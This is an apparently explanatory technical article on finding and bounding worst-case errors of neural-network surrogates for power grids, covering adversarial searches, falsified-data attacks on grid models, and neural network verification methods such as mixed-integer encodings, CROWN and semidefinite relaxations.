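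If so, the searches could vary one more setting than the text states. With the reference voltage fixed, some of the 64 results might need larger changes, and a few might disappear. The bus 12 result would remain, because it changes only V₆. Parker has published the code for the experiment, which should settle both questions.

### How far do the results extend?

All of these results come from one trained surrogate. Training starts from random parameters, and the largest errors can vary a lot between training runs. In the three CANOS-PF training runs by Rivera and colleagues, the largest residual on N-1 cases averaged 6.9 p.u., with a standard deviation of 2.6 p.u. If Parker's surrogate were retrained, its largest error could easily be well above or below 3.7 p.u., possibly at a different bus.

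The grid represents part of the American Electric Power system in the US Midwest in February 1962 and has far more voltage control than systems of the 1990s, according to the University of Washington's *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1999). Five of its 14 buses hold their own voltage, so a search that controls the generators can strongly influence every load bus. The same search would have less influence over voltages on a grid with fewer such buses, where changes in load, which the experiment doesn't test, would probably matter more.

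The searches targeted only voltage magnitude and reactive power, not line flows, which an operator also needs to identify overloads. Because the searches were local, larger errors than those reported may exist even for the two targeted outputs.

Parker did not compare the searches with random sampling. Random sampling might have found errors nearly as large, because there were at most nine settings to vary and the grid was small enough to solve quickly. The errors are real either way, but a comparison would have shown whether optimisation was needed to find them on this grid.

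No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026. The closest thing to a follow-up is Parker's own revision.

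## Do other machine-learning models of the grid fail in the same way?

Other grid models also give bad answers at inputs that a search can find, but several of them fail for different reasons than Parker's surrogate of the 14-bus grid. The models are also used for different tasks, so researchers measure the harm differently.

| Model | What may change | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Network that chooses which lines to switch off | Loads, wildfire risks, weight given to risk | Demand left unserved |
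| Surrogate of DC optimal power flow | Loads | Correction needed to make the dispatch workable, or extra cost |
| Surrogate of AC optimal power flow | Loads | Error in the generator settings |
| Neural state estimator | Measurements | Error in the estimated voltages |
| Classifier of voltage signals | Points of the signal | Wrong label |
| Forecaster of a building's load | Temperature settings and occupancy data | Error in the forecast |
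| DC dispatch program without a neural network | Loads | No workable dispatch exists |

### Switching off lines to prevent wildfires

Utilities in dry regions sometimes switch off power lines in windy weather, because a live line can start a fire. Each line they switch off lowers the risk but may leave customers without power. An exact program for this choice looks for the plan with the highest score:

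(1 − α) × (share of demand served) − α × (share of wildfire risk on lines left on)

The operator sets the weight α between 0 and 1. On a 118-bus grid, the program takes more than 15 hours even with simplified physics, so Chevalier and colleagues trained neural networks to predict its choices from the loads, the risk on each line and α. Each network gives every line a number between 0 and 1, and the line stays on if its number is at least 0.5. The largest of the 12 networks has 9.64 million parameters, although the paper's abstract says more than 10 million.

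Chevalier and colleagues wanted to know how much demand could go unserved if an operator followed such a network. The operator can still adjust the generators after the switching, so the harm is whatever demand remains unserved after the best adjustment. This gives a problem with two levels:

maximise over the inputs [ minimise over generator settings (unserved demand) ]

The outer level is the attacker and the inner level is the defender. The attacker can change each load by up to 25% and vary each line's risk and α between 0.25 and 0.75. The attacker affects the lines only through the network.

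### Why the search gives a guaranteed minimum

The defender's problem contains the AC power flow equations, which make it hard to solve inside another optimisation. Chevalier and colleagues replace them with a relaxation, a set of easier constraints that allows every solution of the original equations and some physically impossible ones. The extra options let the defender do at least as well as in reality, so the relaxed model never overstates the harm. If the best real adjustment leaves 30 megawatts of demand unserved, the relaxed one might leave 25, but never 31.

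The next step turns the two levels into one. The relaxed problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global, and it has a corresponding maximisation problem called its dual. Suppose a town needs d megawatts and its only line can carry 80. The defender's smallest possible cut is d − 80, or zero if the line can carry everything. The dual maximises λ(d − 80) over λ between 0 and 1. At a demand of 100, λ = 1 gives the correct cut of 20, while λ = 0.5 gives 10, which is too low but still a valid lower bound. Replacing the defender's problem with its dual makes both levels maximisations, so a solver can choose the inputs and λ together.

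Chevalier and colleagues solve the combined problem with IPOPT. Because IPOPT is a local solver, the true worst case is at least as bad as the one it finds and may be worse.

The guarantee is incomplete because the solver can't handle an abrupt cut-off at 0.5. It treats a line assigned 0.4 as partly on, when that line would really be off. Chevalier and colleagues took the inputs from each search, switched every line fully on or off, and solved the defender's problem again with the true AC equations. For the smallest network on the 118-bus grid, the unserved demand rose from 10.5 to 28.2. A relaxed version of the problem with the same switching gave almost the same answers as the AC equations, so the defender probably couldn't have done much better.

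### Comparison with random inputs

For each network, Chevalier and colleagues also tried 100 random inputs from the same ranges. Each cell below gives the most unserved demand from the random inputs, then the amount from the search. Both amounts use the true AC equations, with each line fully on or off. The values appear to be in per unit on a 100 MVA base.

| Grid | 32 units per layer | 128 units | 512 units | 2,048 units |
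|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 1.99 / 2.89 | 1.72 / 2.59 | 1.90 / 2.97 | 2.05 / 2.35 |
| 24-bus | 5.8 / 20.8 | 6.4 / 20.4 | 6.8 / 20.8 | 7.3 / 19.0 |
| 118-bus | 23.1 / 28.2 | 28.9 / 35.8 | 27.2 / 39.1 | 27.2 / 38.7 |

The search found between 1.1 and 3.6 times as much unserved demand as random sampling did. A hundred random samples is not many, but they took roughly as much computing time as one search. A search took between 1 and 31 seconds, and solving the defender's problem for one fixed input was typically about 100 times faster.

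Higher demand explains some of the gap. In the 14-bus example that Chevalier and colleagues plot, the search raised most active loads to their upper limit, which independent random sampling almost never does. On the 118-bus grid, raising every load by 25% adds about 10.6 p.u. of demand, which could account for most of the 5 to 12 p.u. gaps in the table. On the 24-bus grid, the same increase adds only about 7 p.u., but the gaps are between 12 and 15 p.u., so the search must also have found worse switching. A better baseline would have set every active load to its maximum and sampled only the other inputs.

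Chevalier and colleagues also discarded random samples for which the defender's problem had no numerical solution. On the 118-bus grid, this happened when the largest networks switched off many lines. Those samples may have been among the most harmful, so the results from random sampling could be too low.

The search also lowered most reactive loads in the 14-bus example, which is surprising because high reactive demand usually makes a grid harder to serve. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that the exact program can switch off more lines when reactive demand is low and still deliver the same active power. If so, the neural network would have learned this pattern, and the search could lower reactive loads to make it turn lines off.

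### Did the switching networks make a mistake?

A large amount of unserved demand doesn't prove that a network's decision was bad. For one of the 14-bus networks, the search found an input that left 2.97 p.u. of demand unserved, more than 90% of the highest demand it could set. But the search could also raise α, the weight the operator chooses, to 0.75. At that weight, leaving every line on scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and a complete blackout scores zero, so the exact program might have cut off most customers too.

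Chevalier and colleagues acknowledge that the harm could come from poor training or from adverse conditions. Comparing the networks with the exact program at the inputs they found would distinguish these causes, but they don't report that comparison. It should be practical on at least the 14-bus grid. The results are good evidence that following these networks could leave many customers without power, but weaker evidence that the networks predict badly. Parker's search avoids this ambiguity because it compares the surrogate's output with the correct answer for the same input.

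### Dispatch surrogates

DC optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator outputs using the linear DC approximation. A surrogate can predict outputs that don't add up to the demand or that overload a line, so its predictions may need correcting. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts and the surrogate predicts 60 from one generator and 46 from another. The nearest workable outputs are 57 and 43, which lowers each generator by 3 megawatts. If the first generator can't run below 60, the second has to drop by the full 6 megawatts, to 40.

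Tekeler (2026), in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, searches for the demand at which this correction is largest:

maximise over loads [ minimise over workable dispatches (distance from the surrogate's proposal) ]

The problem has the same structure as the line-switching search, and Tekeler also uses a dual to combine the two levels. But DC power flow is already linear, so the defender's problem needs no relaxation. A global solver found the proven worst case on 3-bus and 14-bus grids. On 37-bus grids, the smallest remaining gap between the largest correction found and the proven upper bound was 55%. The poster's abstract shows that the worst case can be computed on a small grid, but it doesn't show that the worst case is large, because it gives no sizes for the corrections.

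Other researchers measure the harm as extra cost. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) formulates a search for the demand that produces the largest cost gap between the surrogate's dispatch and the cheapest one, including a penalty for overloaded lines. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) cites three earlier studies of dispatch and optimal power flow surrogates in which the worst case was often orders of magnitude worse than the average. In one of those studies, the average excess cost could be below 1%. This gap between worst case and average is the closest parallel to Parker's finding, although the 2025 paper argues that rejecting surrogates on their worst case alone is too pessimistic.

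### Where AC dispatch surrogates are least accurate

In *An Analysis of the Reliability of AC Optimal Power Flow*, Dinh, Fioretto and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in the errors rather than the largest error. They trained plain feedforward neural networks to predict each generator's active power and voltage setting, mainly on grids with 118, 162 and 300 buses. They varied demand by up to 20% from normal and generated the test cases with the same random procedure as the training cases.

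The errors were largest for generators whose correct output changes abruptly with demand. For example, if a cheap generator can supply 100 megawatts and an expensive one covers the rest, the expensive one produces nothing until demand passes 100 megawatts, and then its output rises by one megawatt for each extra megawatt of demand. A surrogate that smooths over this change will predict output from the expensive generator before demand reaches 100 megawatts. On a real grid, line and voltage limits add more of these changes, and a generator's output may rise, fall and rise again as demand grows.

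Dinh and colleagues approximate each generator's output as a series of straight segments. They score its complexity by multiplying the number of segments by their average slope and by the spread of the slopes raised to a chosen power. Errors generally rose with this score. The most expensive quarter of generators had the most erratic outputs, because these generators usually stand idle until demand rises sharply. Using larger neural networks didn't reduce the errors much.

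On the 118-bus grid, the abrupt changes occurred at demand levels where several buses had reached their upper voltage limit. Adding the grid's constraints to the training objective reduced the average error on the 118-bus grid from 23.6% to 2.9%, measured after correcting each prediction to a workable dispatch. On the 300-bus grid, the same change raised this error from 0.2% to 1.1%, even though the average excess cost fell from 17% to 0.3%. These figures are averages over random test cases, and a search could probably find larger errors.

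### Falsified data

Research on misleading inputs to grid models began with deliberate attacks. Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, tested a network that sorts voltage signals into normal ones and three kinds of disturbance. They calculated which points of a signal most affected the network's error, then moved those points slightly to increase it. The attacker needed only a copy of the network trained on similar data. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 67.5% when they changed 40% of the points. The introduction claims that the network misclassified more than 70% of the altered signals, which doesn't match that result.

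Chen and colleagues also attacked a model that forecasts the electricity use of a simulated office building in Seattle. Changes averaging about 2% in the temperature settings and 12% in the occupancy data raised its average error from 5% to 55%. They calculated this error assuming that the building's real consumption stayed the same, which is correct if someone falsifies the data. But if the temperature settings really changed, the consumption would change too.

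The same distinction applies to state estimators, which infer a grid's voltages from incomplete measurements. Afrin and Ardakanian (2024), in *On Brittleness of Data-Driven Distribution System State Estimation to Targeted Attacks*, studied a neural estimator for a 33-bus local network with voltage sensors at six buses. They falsified its measurements to make it overestimate the voltages at the other 27 buses, which can produce a false "safe" result. For example, if the estimate is 5% too high, a bus at 0.92 p.u. appears to be at 0.966, inside the usual range of 0.95 to 1.05.

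When the attacker had full knowledge of the estimator, the attack raised most of the estimates, some to around 1.15 p.u. When the attacker had only a separately trained copy, some estimates rose and others fell. Afrin and Ardakanian concede that an attacker is unlikely to have full access, and larger changes to the measurements are easier to detect.

The conventional estimator was easier to manipulate in one respect, because an attacker who knows the grid's equations can shift its estimates by a chosen amount without triggering the usual check for bad data. The same false measurements caused large but unpredictable errors in the neural estimator. Researchers are now also studying falsified inputs to dispatch surrogates, as in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026).

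### When the conventional program has no answer

A search can also find damaging inputs where no neural network is involved. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, looked for the smallest change in loads that leaves DC optimal power flow with no solution, however the generators respond. (Parker's summary describes these as loads at which a DC solution fails under the AC equations, which is a different problem.)

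Two programs bound the size of the smallest change that makes the problem unsolvable. One finds an upper bound by searching for a small change that does so. The other finds a lower bound by searching for a rule that lets the generators respond successfully to every change up to a certain size. If the two bounds are equal, no smaller damaging change exists. They matched to within 1% on six of the seven test grids.

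The size is the square root of the sum of the squared load changes. It was 0.42 p.u. on the 14-bus grid, 0.12 on the 30-bus grid and 0.23 on the 57-bus grid. For the 118-bus grid, Chevalier and Wheeler could show only that it lies between 0.64 and 0.76.

These numbers can make a change look smaller than it is. The 14-bus result matches a simple calculation. The generators in the standard case can produce 399 megawatts and the 11 loads take 259, so adding about 13 megawatts to each load, a 54% increase in total demand, exhausts the supply. The 57-bus result is more surprising, because slight increases at some buses and slight decreases at others were enough.

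### Which failures have the same cause?

If Parker's surrogate failed because its training data included too few low-voltage cases, surrogates of optimal power flow have a similar weakness wherever the correct dispatch changes abruptly over a narrow range of demand. But those abrupt changes come from equipment limits, which the power flow equations in Parker's experiment don't include. A surrogate of a power flow program that enforces generators' reactive power limits would also have to approximate such changes.

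The attacks with falsified data exploit nearly the opposite weakness, because the network's output changes when the correct answer hasn't. A power flow surrogate could respond too strongly to some changes and too weakly to others, but the 14-bus results are evidence only of too weak a response.

In Chevalier and Wheeler's search, the DC program correctly reports that no workable dispatch exists, so no model makes a wrong prediction. A surrogate given the same loads would normally still return a dispatch, which would make their load changes useful test cases for DC dispatch surrogates.

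## Can the largest possible error be bounded?

Researchers have bounded the largest errors of small neural networks that model AC power flow. Parker's surrogate is far larger and does a harder version of the task.

A search gives a lower bound on the largest error, and a verification program gives an upper bound by proving that no allowed input has an error above it. If the two bounds are equal, the engineer knows the largest error exactly.

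An operator could use a ceiling on the error as a safety margin. If a surrogate provably never predicts a voltage more than 0.02 p.u. too high, and the lowest permitted voltage is 0.94, then any bus with a predicted voltage of 0.96 or more is safe. With a ceiling of 0.2, the prediction would have to be at least 1.14, which is above the 14-bus grid's upper limit of 1.06, so no prediction could count as safe.

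To see where a ceiling comes from, take the two-bus grid and the straight-line surrogate, which predicts a voltage of 1 − 0.2254Q for loads Q from 0 to 1.2. The prediction and the true voltage both fall as the load rises. Over the whole range, the prediction is at most 1 and the true voltage is at least 0.6, so the surrogate can't predict more than 0.4 too high. This ceiling is valid but three times too high, because it compares a prediction at zero load with a true voltage at full load. Cutting the range into equal pieces and repeating the calculation for each piece brings it down:

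| Pieces | Ceiling on over-prediction (p.u.) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.15 |
| True maximum | 0.13 |

To prove a ceiling of 0.15 on the error, an engineer can subdivide only the upper half of the range, because the lower half already has a ceiling of 0.14. Subdividing selectively matters more with several inputs, because the number of pieces grows quickly with each added input.

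### Writing a ReLU exactly

A solver can represent the kink in a ReLU, max(0, z), exactly with one yes-or-no variable. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1, y is the ReLU's output, and b is either 0 or 1. The conditions are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ b, y ≤ z + 1 − b.

If b = 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0, and the second then allows only z ≤ 0. If b = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first allows only z ≥ 0. For a general range from l to u, the last two conditions become y ≤ ub and y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

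Everything else in a plain layered network is multiplication by constants and addition, so the whole network can be written as linear conditions with one yes-or-no variable per ReLU. This is a mixed-integer linear program, and solvers such as Gurobi can find its maximum and prove that no larger value exists. A network with 25 ReLUs has about 34 million yes-or-no combinations, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰. The solver rules out most combinations in large groups without trying them, but the work can still grow very quickly with the number of ReLUs.

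### The first guarantees for grid models

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) used this encoding to find the worst predictions of networks trained on DC optimal power flow. Each network had 150 ReLUs and took the loads as input, which could vary independently from 60% to 100% of their maximum. The researchers compared the largest limit violation among 100,000 training and test cases with the largest the solver could find anywhere in that range, and averaged the results over five networks per grid.

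| Grid | Generator limits: worst in data (MW) | Generator limits: worst from solver (MW) | Line limits: worst in data (MW) | Line limits: worst from solver (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | 52 | 271 | 37 | 120 |
| 57-bus | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 118-bus | 149 | 998 | 16 | 511 |
| 300-bus | 475 | 3,659 | 693 | 3,449 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst line violation was almost 33 times as large as the worst in the data. The worst generator violation equalled 23.5% of the grid's maximum load, although the average violation on test cases was only about 8 megawatts. On the 57-bus grid, according to the solver, no load pattern in the range could exceed a line limit. Computing tight ranges for the ReLU inputs took 3.4 minutes on average, and solving the problems took another 1.4 minutes.

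Venzke and colleagues describe these results as exact, but the reported values might be too low. They fixed the state of every ReLU that was always on or always off across the 100,000 cases, which removed more than half of the binary variables. In this encoding, fixing a variable also excludes every input at which the ReLU would switch, and the true worst case could be at one of those inputs.

A limit violation depends only on the network's output and some fixed numbers, but measuring the distance between the prediction and the correct dispatch requires adding the conditions for an optimal dispatch to the program. These conditions need more binary variables. On the 118-bus grid, the largest distance for a single generator was 266% of its operating range, compared with 35% in the data, and the calculation took about 26 minutes. On the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, the solver did not finish within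 three hours.

In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) computed similar guarantees for networks trained partly on the physical equations. They then studied the AC problem.

### Why AC power flow is so much harder

Once the solver has fixed each ReLU as active or inactive, the DC problem becomes a linear program, and the solver can find its true maximum quickly. The AC problem still contains products of unknown voltages at that stage, so it does not reduce to a linear program.

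The usual formulation splits each bus voltage into a real and an imaginary part, which removes the sines and cosines from the power flow equations and makes every power injection a sum of products of two voltage parts. Such a sum can have several peaks. For example, if one part v lies between −1 and 2, then v² has a peak of 1 at v = −1 and a peak of 4 at v = 2. To prove that v² never exceeds 4, the solver has to divide the range of v into pieces, in addition to determining the state of each ReLU. A 39-bus grid has 77 of these voltage parts.

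Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, ran into this difficulty with a network that predicts generator outputs from loads. Checking the generator limits was still a linear problem with binary variables, but checking the line limits required the AC equations because line currents depend on the voltages. They found that simpler convex versions of those equations gave no useful bound, so they used the exact equations. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis report that Gurobi could not finish the line-flow problem for the 39-bus grid within five hours, even though the network had only 20 ReLUs per layer.

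### Bounding a network with straight lines

An alternative is to give up the exact maximum and compute a ceiling quickly. A tiny network shows how much accuracy this can cost. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

The two terms are identical, so y is always 0. A program that bounds each part separately can't see this.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each term. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds the difference between the two ReLUs by 1 − 0 = 1, even though one may never be 1 at an input where the other is 0. This is the same mistake as comparing the prediction at zero load with the true voltage at full load.

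A linear relaxation, which lets b in the exact encoding take any value between 0 and 1, keeps some of the connection to x. Each ReLU's output can then lie anywhere in a triangle whose lower edges are 0 and x and whose upper edge is the line (x + 1)/2. The difference between the two ReLUs is largest at x = 0, where the first can be as high as 0.5 and the second as low as 0, so the ceiling is 0.5. The triangle grows if the program uses looser bounds on each ReLU's input. With assumed ranges of −10 to 10, the ceiling would be 5. Tight input ranges are therefore worth the minutes that Venzke and colleagues spent on them.

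Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the error. Both terms are 0 when x is negative and equal x when x is positive, so the upper bound is 0 in each half.

CROWN, a family of verification programs, combines these ideas. Bound propagation replaces each uncertain ReLU with one straight line above it and one below it, then traces the lines back through the layers to the input. This bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the input. Finding the largest value of a linear function over a box takes almost no computation, because each input is set to one end of its range.

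The basic version uses a simple rule to choose the slope of each lower line. In the tiny network, a lower line αx gives a ceiling of 0.5 + |0.5 − α|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives a ceiling of 1, no better than interval arithmetic. Another version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to lower the ceiling. Here it would reach α = 0.5, which gives a ceiling of 0.5.

If the ceiling is still too high, β-CROWN uses branch-and-bound:

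1. Pick an uncertain ReLU and create two branches, one where its input z is at least zero and one where it is at most zero.
2. In the first branch, add βz to the quantity being maximised, where β is a number of zero or more. Because z is never negative in this branch, the extra term can't push the result below the true maximum. The other branch uses −βz.
3. Adjust α and β to make each branch's ceiling as low as possible.
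4. Discard a branch once its ceiling is below the value to be proved, and split the remaining ones again.
5. Stop when no branches remain, or when the program finds a real input that breaks the claim.

Most of this work is repeated passes through the network, so it runs well on a GPU. In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) tested the combined program, α,β-CROWN, on a 1,000-ReLU network for DC optimal power flow on a 300-bus grid. They checked whether any loads within 25% of normal could make the network set any of 68 generators above its limit. With the limits raised to 120% of normal, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that no such loads existed, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. When a violation existed, α,β-CROWN found it in about six seconds and Gurobi took 35 to 43 seconds.

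The researchers checked all 68 limits in one run by adding layers to the network. The smaller of two numbers x and y is x − ReLU(x − y), so a few extra ReLUs can find the generator with the least room below its limit. They also worked out how to add linear grid equations to the proof, but tested this only on a 4-bus grid with a network of four ReLUs. None of these tests included the AC equations.

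### From yes-or-no answers to a maximum

A program like α,β-CROWN answers a question such as "does the violation ever exceed 0.2?", while an engineer wants to know the largest violation. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, obtain it with a binary search. On the two-bus grid, the search could start with the over-prediction somewhere between 0 and 0.4:

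| Question: can the over-prediction exceed... | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2? | No, with proof | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.1? | Yes, it is 0.13 at a load of 1.2 | 0.13 to 0.2 |
| 0.165? | No, with proof | 0.13 to 0.165 |
| 0.1475? | No, with proof | 0.13 to 0.1475 |

If the verifier runs out of time while checking a value, the search moves on to higher ones. The final upper bound is still valid, but it may be much higher than necessary.

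Giraud and colleagues applied this method to dispatch networks for grids of up to 793 buses. One kind of network predicts every bus voltage from the loads, and exact formulas then give the generator outputs and line currents. Those formulas contain products of voltages, so the researchers used GenBaB, an extension of CROWN that can also split the range of a curved function. The violations of the generators' active power limits for networks with ordinary training were as follows.

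| Grid | Largest in 5,000 test cases (p.u.) | Proven ceiling (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 0.10 | 69 |
| 118-bus | 1.21 | 71 |
| 300-bus | 3.80 | 172 |
| 793-bus | 0.75 | 3,820 |

On the usual 100 MVA base, 3,820 p.u. is 382,000 megawatts, about 29 times the total load of the 793-bus grid. The bound is valid but too large to use in running a grid. Giraud and colleagues attribute such values to loose relaxations and to time limits of 100 or 300 seconds. Using a network's own bounds in its training lowers them greatly.

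Even a low upper bound of this kind would not be enough for a power flow surrogate, because it limits how far the predicted state can violate equipment limits without comparing that state with the true one. If a surrogate predicts 0.98 p.u. at a bus where the true voltage is 0.90 p.u., the predicted voltage violates no limit.

### Sequential Targeted Tightening

A proof that bounds the error itself must account for the true power flow. Jalving, Eydenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning with optimization-based guarantees*, bounded the error this way for neural networks on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids. An earlier conference talk by the same group, *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Surrogates with Optimization-Based Guarantees* (2021), describes the method, which keeps the ReLUs exact and replaces the power flow equations with a relaxation. An upper bound on the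 error in the relaxed problem also holds for the real one. Networks trained partly on the physical equations had better worst-case guarantees than those trained only on data.

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis relax both the ReLUs and the equations, then repair most of the damage step by step. They call this Sequential Targeted Tightening. Their networks receive the real and imaginary parts of the bus voltages and predict the squared voltage magnitudes, power injections and squared line currents. For each output i, they want a ceiling on

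xᵀMᵢx − NNᵢ(x),

where x is the list of voltage parts, xᵀMᵢx is the exact formula for the output, and NNᵢ is the network's prediction. This covers predictions that are too low, and reversing the sign covers those that are too high. The proof includes only voltages at which the network's own predictions stay within the grid's limits. The ceiling therefore applies when the surrogate reports an acceptable state, which is when a false "safe" can occur.

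The method works as follows:

1. **Replace each product with a new variable.** For a single voltage V, write S in place of V². The formula is now linear, but nothing yet connects S to V.
2. **Restore part of the connection.** Requiring S = V² would bring back the original difficulty, so the method requires only S ≥ V². With many variables, the equivalent rule is that a matrix of all the products must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. The result is a semidefinite program, which is convex.
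3. **Treat the ReLU variables in the same way.** A number b is 0 or 1 exactly when b² = b. After the replacement, b can take any value between 0 and 1.
4. **Add product constraints.** If two quantities can't be negative, neither can their product. Suppose V lies between 0.6 and 1. Then (V − 0.6)(1 − V) ≥ 0, which becomes S ≤ 1.6V − 0.6. At V = 0.8, S must now lie between 0.64 and 0.68, while before this step it had no upper limit.
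5. **Solve, check and repeat.** Start with a small set of product constraints and solve the problem. Find the omitted constraints that the answer violates most, add them, and solve again.

The fifth step is necessary because there are too many products to include them all. The 14-bus problem has 398 linear constraints, and multiplying each one by all 398 gives 158,404 products. In one example, adding eight constraints in each of four rounds was enough to make about 2,500 others hold as well.

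Each new constraint removes only impossible combinations, so the upper bound on the error can fall from round to round but never below the true maximum error. An engineer can therefore stop once the bound is low enough for the intended use. The method can also stop when the matrix is close to one that a real set of voltages and ReLU states could produce.

### How did it compare with Gurobi?

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis tested the power injections at five highly connected buses on each grid, and every load could vary by up to 50%. They ran ten rounds for each problem, then gave Gurobi the same amount of time on the exact version. The table shows Gurobi's upper bound divided by theirs, so a value above 1 means theirs was lower.

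| Grid | ReLUs | Active power: mean ratio (range) | Reactive power: mean ratio (range) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 25 | 10.1 (0.98–24) | 8.5 (1.5–13.2) | 12 s |
| 57-bus | 50 | 3.7 (0.29–8.0) | 2.1 (0.37–6.5) | 4.6–5.4 min |
| 118-bus | 75 | 2.2 (0.48–5.9) | 0.91 (0.4–1.8) | 13–14 min |
| 200-bus | 100 | 949 (5.4–1,880) | 273 (1.8–617) | 38–43 min |

The new method usually gave a lower ceiling than Gurobi, but Gurobi's was lower in some cases on every grid except the largest. For reactive power on the 118-bus grid, Gurobi's ceilings were lower on average. Averaging the ratios also slightly favours the new method. If each program's ceiling were half the other's in one of two cases, the ratios would be 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 instead of 1.

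Gurobi's clearest advantage was in finding the largest over-prediction of a squared voltage on the 57-bus grid. It found the exact answer almost 100 times faster than the new method got close to it. The squared voltage has a minus sign in that problem, so the quadratic part has a single peak and causes no difficulty, and only the ReLUs need branching. An engineer could reasonably run both programs and keep the smaller upper bound.

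The ratios don't show how close either ceiling is to the true largest error. If that error were 0.01, ceilings of 10 and 1 would have a ratio of 10, but neither would be useful. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis leave aside the size and quality of the ceilings because these depend on the training and the intended use. In the squared-voltage example, where Gurobi found the exact largest error, their ceiling was within 5% of it. Gurobi also records the largest error it has found so far, so they could have reported a floor and a ceiling for every case.

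Numerical accuracy was the biggest practical problem. The numbers in a trained network differ by orders of magnitude, and multiplying constraints together widens the spread. The researchers loosened the solver's tolerances to 10⁻⁶ and still had convergence trouble in several tests. If a solver stops early or satisfies the constraints only approximately, the value it returns could be slightly below the true ceiling. The solver's answer would need an extra check before it could serve as a proof in a safety case.

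Time is another limit, because each run bounds one output in one direction. At the speeds in the table, bounding all 82 outputs of the 14-bus network in both directions would take about half an hour, and bounding all 726 for the 118-bus network would take about 13 days. An operator would have to repeat the work after each retraining, and possibly for each line outage.

### From power to voltage

The networks in these tests predict power from voltage, which a short formula can also calculate, so the true answer can be written directly into the proof. According to Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, Jalving and colleagues verified a similar mapping. A power flow surrogate predicts voltage from power. No short formula exists for that calculation, and the equations may have several solutions.

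On the two-bus grid, the balance equation is V² − V + 0.2Q = 0. The relaxation replaces V² with S and requires only that S ≥ V². This gives S = V − 0.2Q and allows every voltage between the low and normal solutions. At a load of 0.5, that range is 0.113 to 0.887. The highest voltage allowed is the correct one, so the relaxation does not loosen the upper bound on under-prediction. But it greatly loosens the upper bound on over-prediction, which is the error that causes a false "safe".

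A product constraint can fix this if the engineer knows how low the normal voltage can go. For loads up to 1.2, it never falls below 0.6, so S ≤ 1.6V − 0.6 applies. Putting this into the balance equation gives V ≥ 1 − Q/3. The straight-line surrogate then over-predicts by at most

(1 − 0.2254Q) − (1 − Q/3) ≈ 0.108Q,

which is 0.13 at a load of 1.2. The search found the same value, so the floor and ceiling meet.

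This success depends on choosing the right lowest voltage:

| Lowest voltage in the proof (p.u.) | Ceiling on over-prediction (p.u.) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | The low-voltage solution at a load of 1.2 counts as a true answer |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | The ceiling is exact |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | The proof leaves out all loads above 0.8 |

The last row is the most dangerous, because the proof makes the surrogate look excellent only by excluding the inputs where it fails. On a large grid, an engineer wouldn't know the lowest normal voltage in advance, and finding it would be another hard optimisation problem. The proof also excludes inputs for which the power flow has no solution, as do Parker's searches.

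Giraud and colleagues met the same obstacle with their other kind of network, which predicts only generator settings and leaves a conventional solver to calculate the rest of the grid's state. Bound propagation needs a fixed sequence of formulas, which an iterative solver doesn't provide, so they could bound the generator settings but not the resulting line flows or the voltages at other buses. They list provable limits on the power flow solution as future work. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis sketch how their method might handle a network that takes loads as input, but do not test this.

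### Could these methods handle a graph network?

None of these works verifies a graph neural network. The same encoding could in principle be used for a graph network made of ReLUs and additions, but the network's size would be a serious problem. CANOS-PF on the 14-bus grid updates 128 numbers at each of 14 buses in each of 15 rounds. If it applies one ReLU to each number, the bus updates alone need about 27,000 ReLUs, and the messages along the lines need additional ones.

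The largest matrix that Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis solved had 599 rows, one for each input and two for each of the 100 ReLUs. The corresponding matrix for CANOS-PF would have at least 54,000 rows and almost three billion entries. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis consider matrices with many more than 599 rows impractical, and suggest looking for relaxations that avoid such matrices or exploit their many zeros.

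Bound propagation can handle many more ReLUs, but its bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Each of the verified power flow networks in the Gurobi comparison has a single layer of ReLUs that corrects a linear approximation. In CANOS-PF, the error from replacing ReLUs with straight-line bounds in one round would widen the input ranges in the next, and this would happen 15 times. The upper bounds of Giraud and colleagues were already far too high for ordinary three-layer networks.

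Bounding the error might be manageable over a narrower input range. Machine-learning researchers developed tools like α,β-CROWN mainly to check small changes around one input, where most ReLUs can't switch and therefore need no relaxation. An operator could try to bound a surrogate's error only for settings close to the grid's present state, and redo the proof as conditions change. The proof would still have to include the true power flow, although low-voltage solutions should be easier to exclude close to a known solution. The guarantee would not cover a sudden outage or an optimiser that moves several generator settings to their limits.

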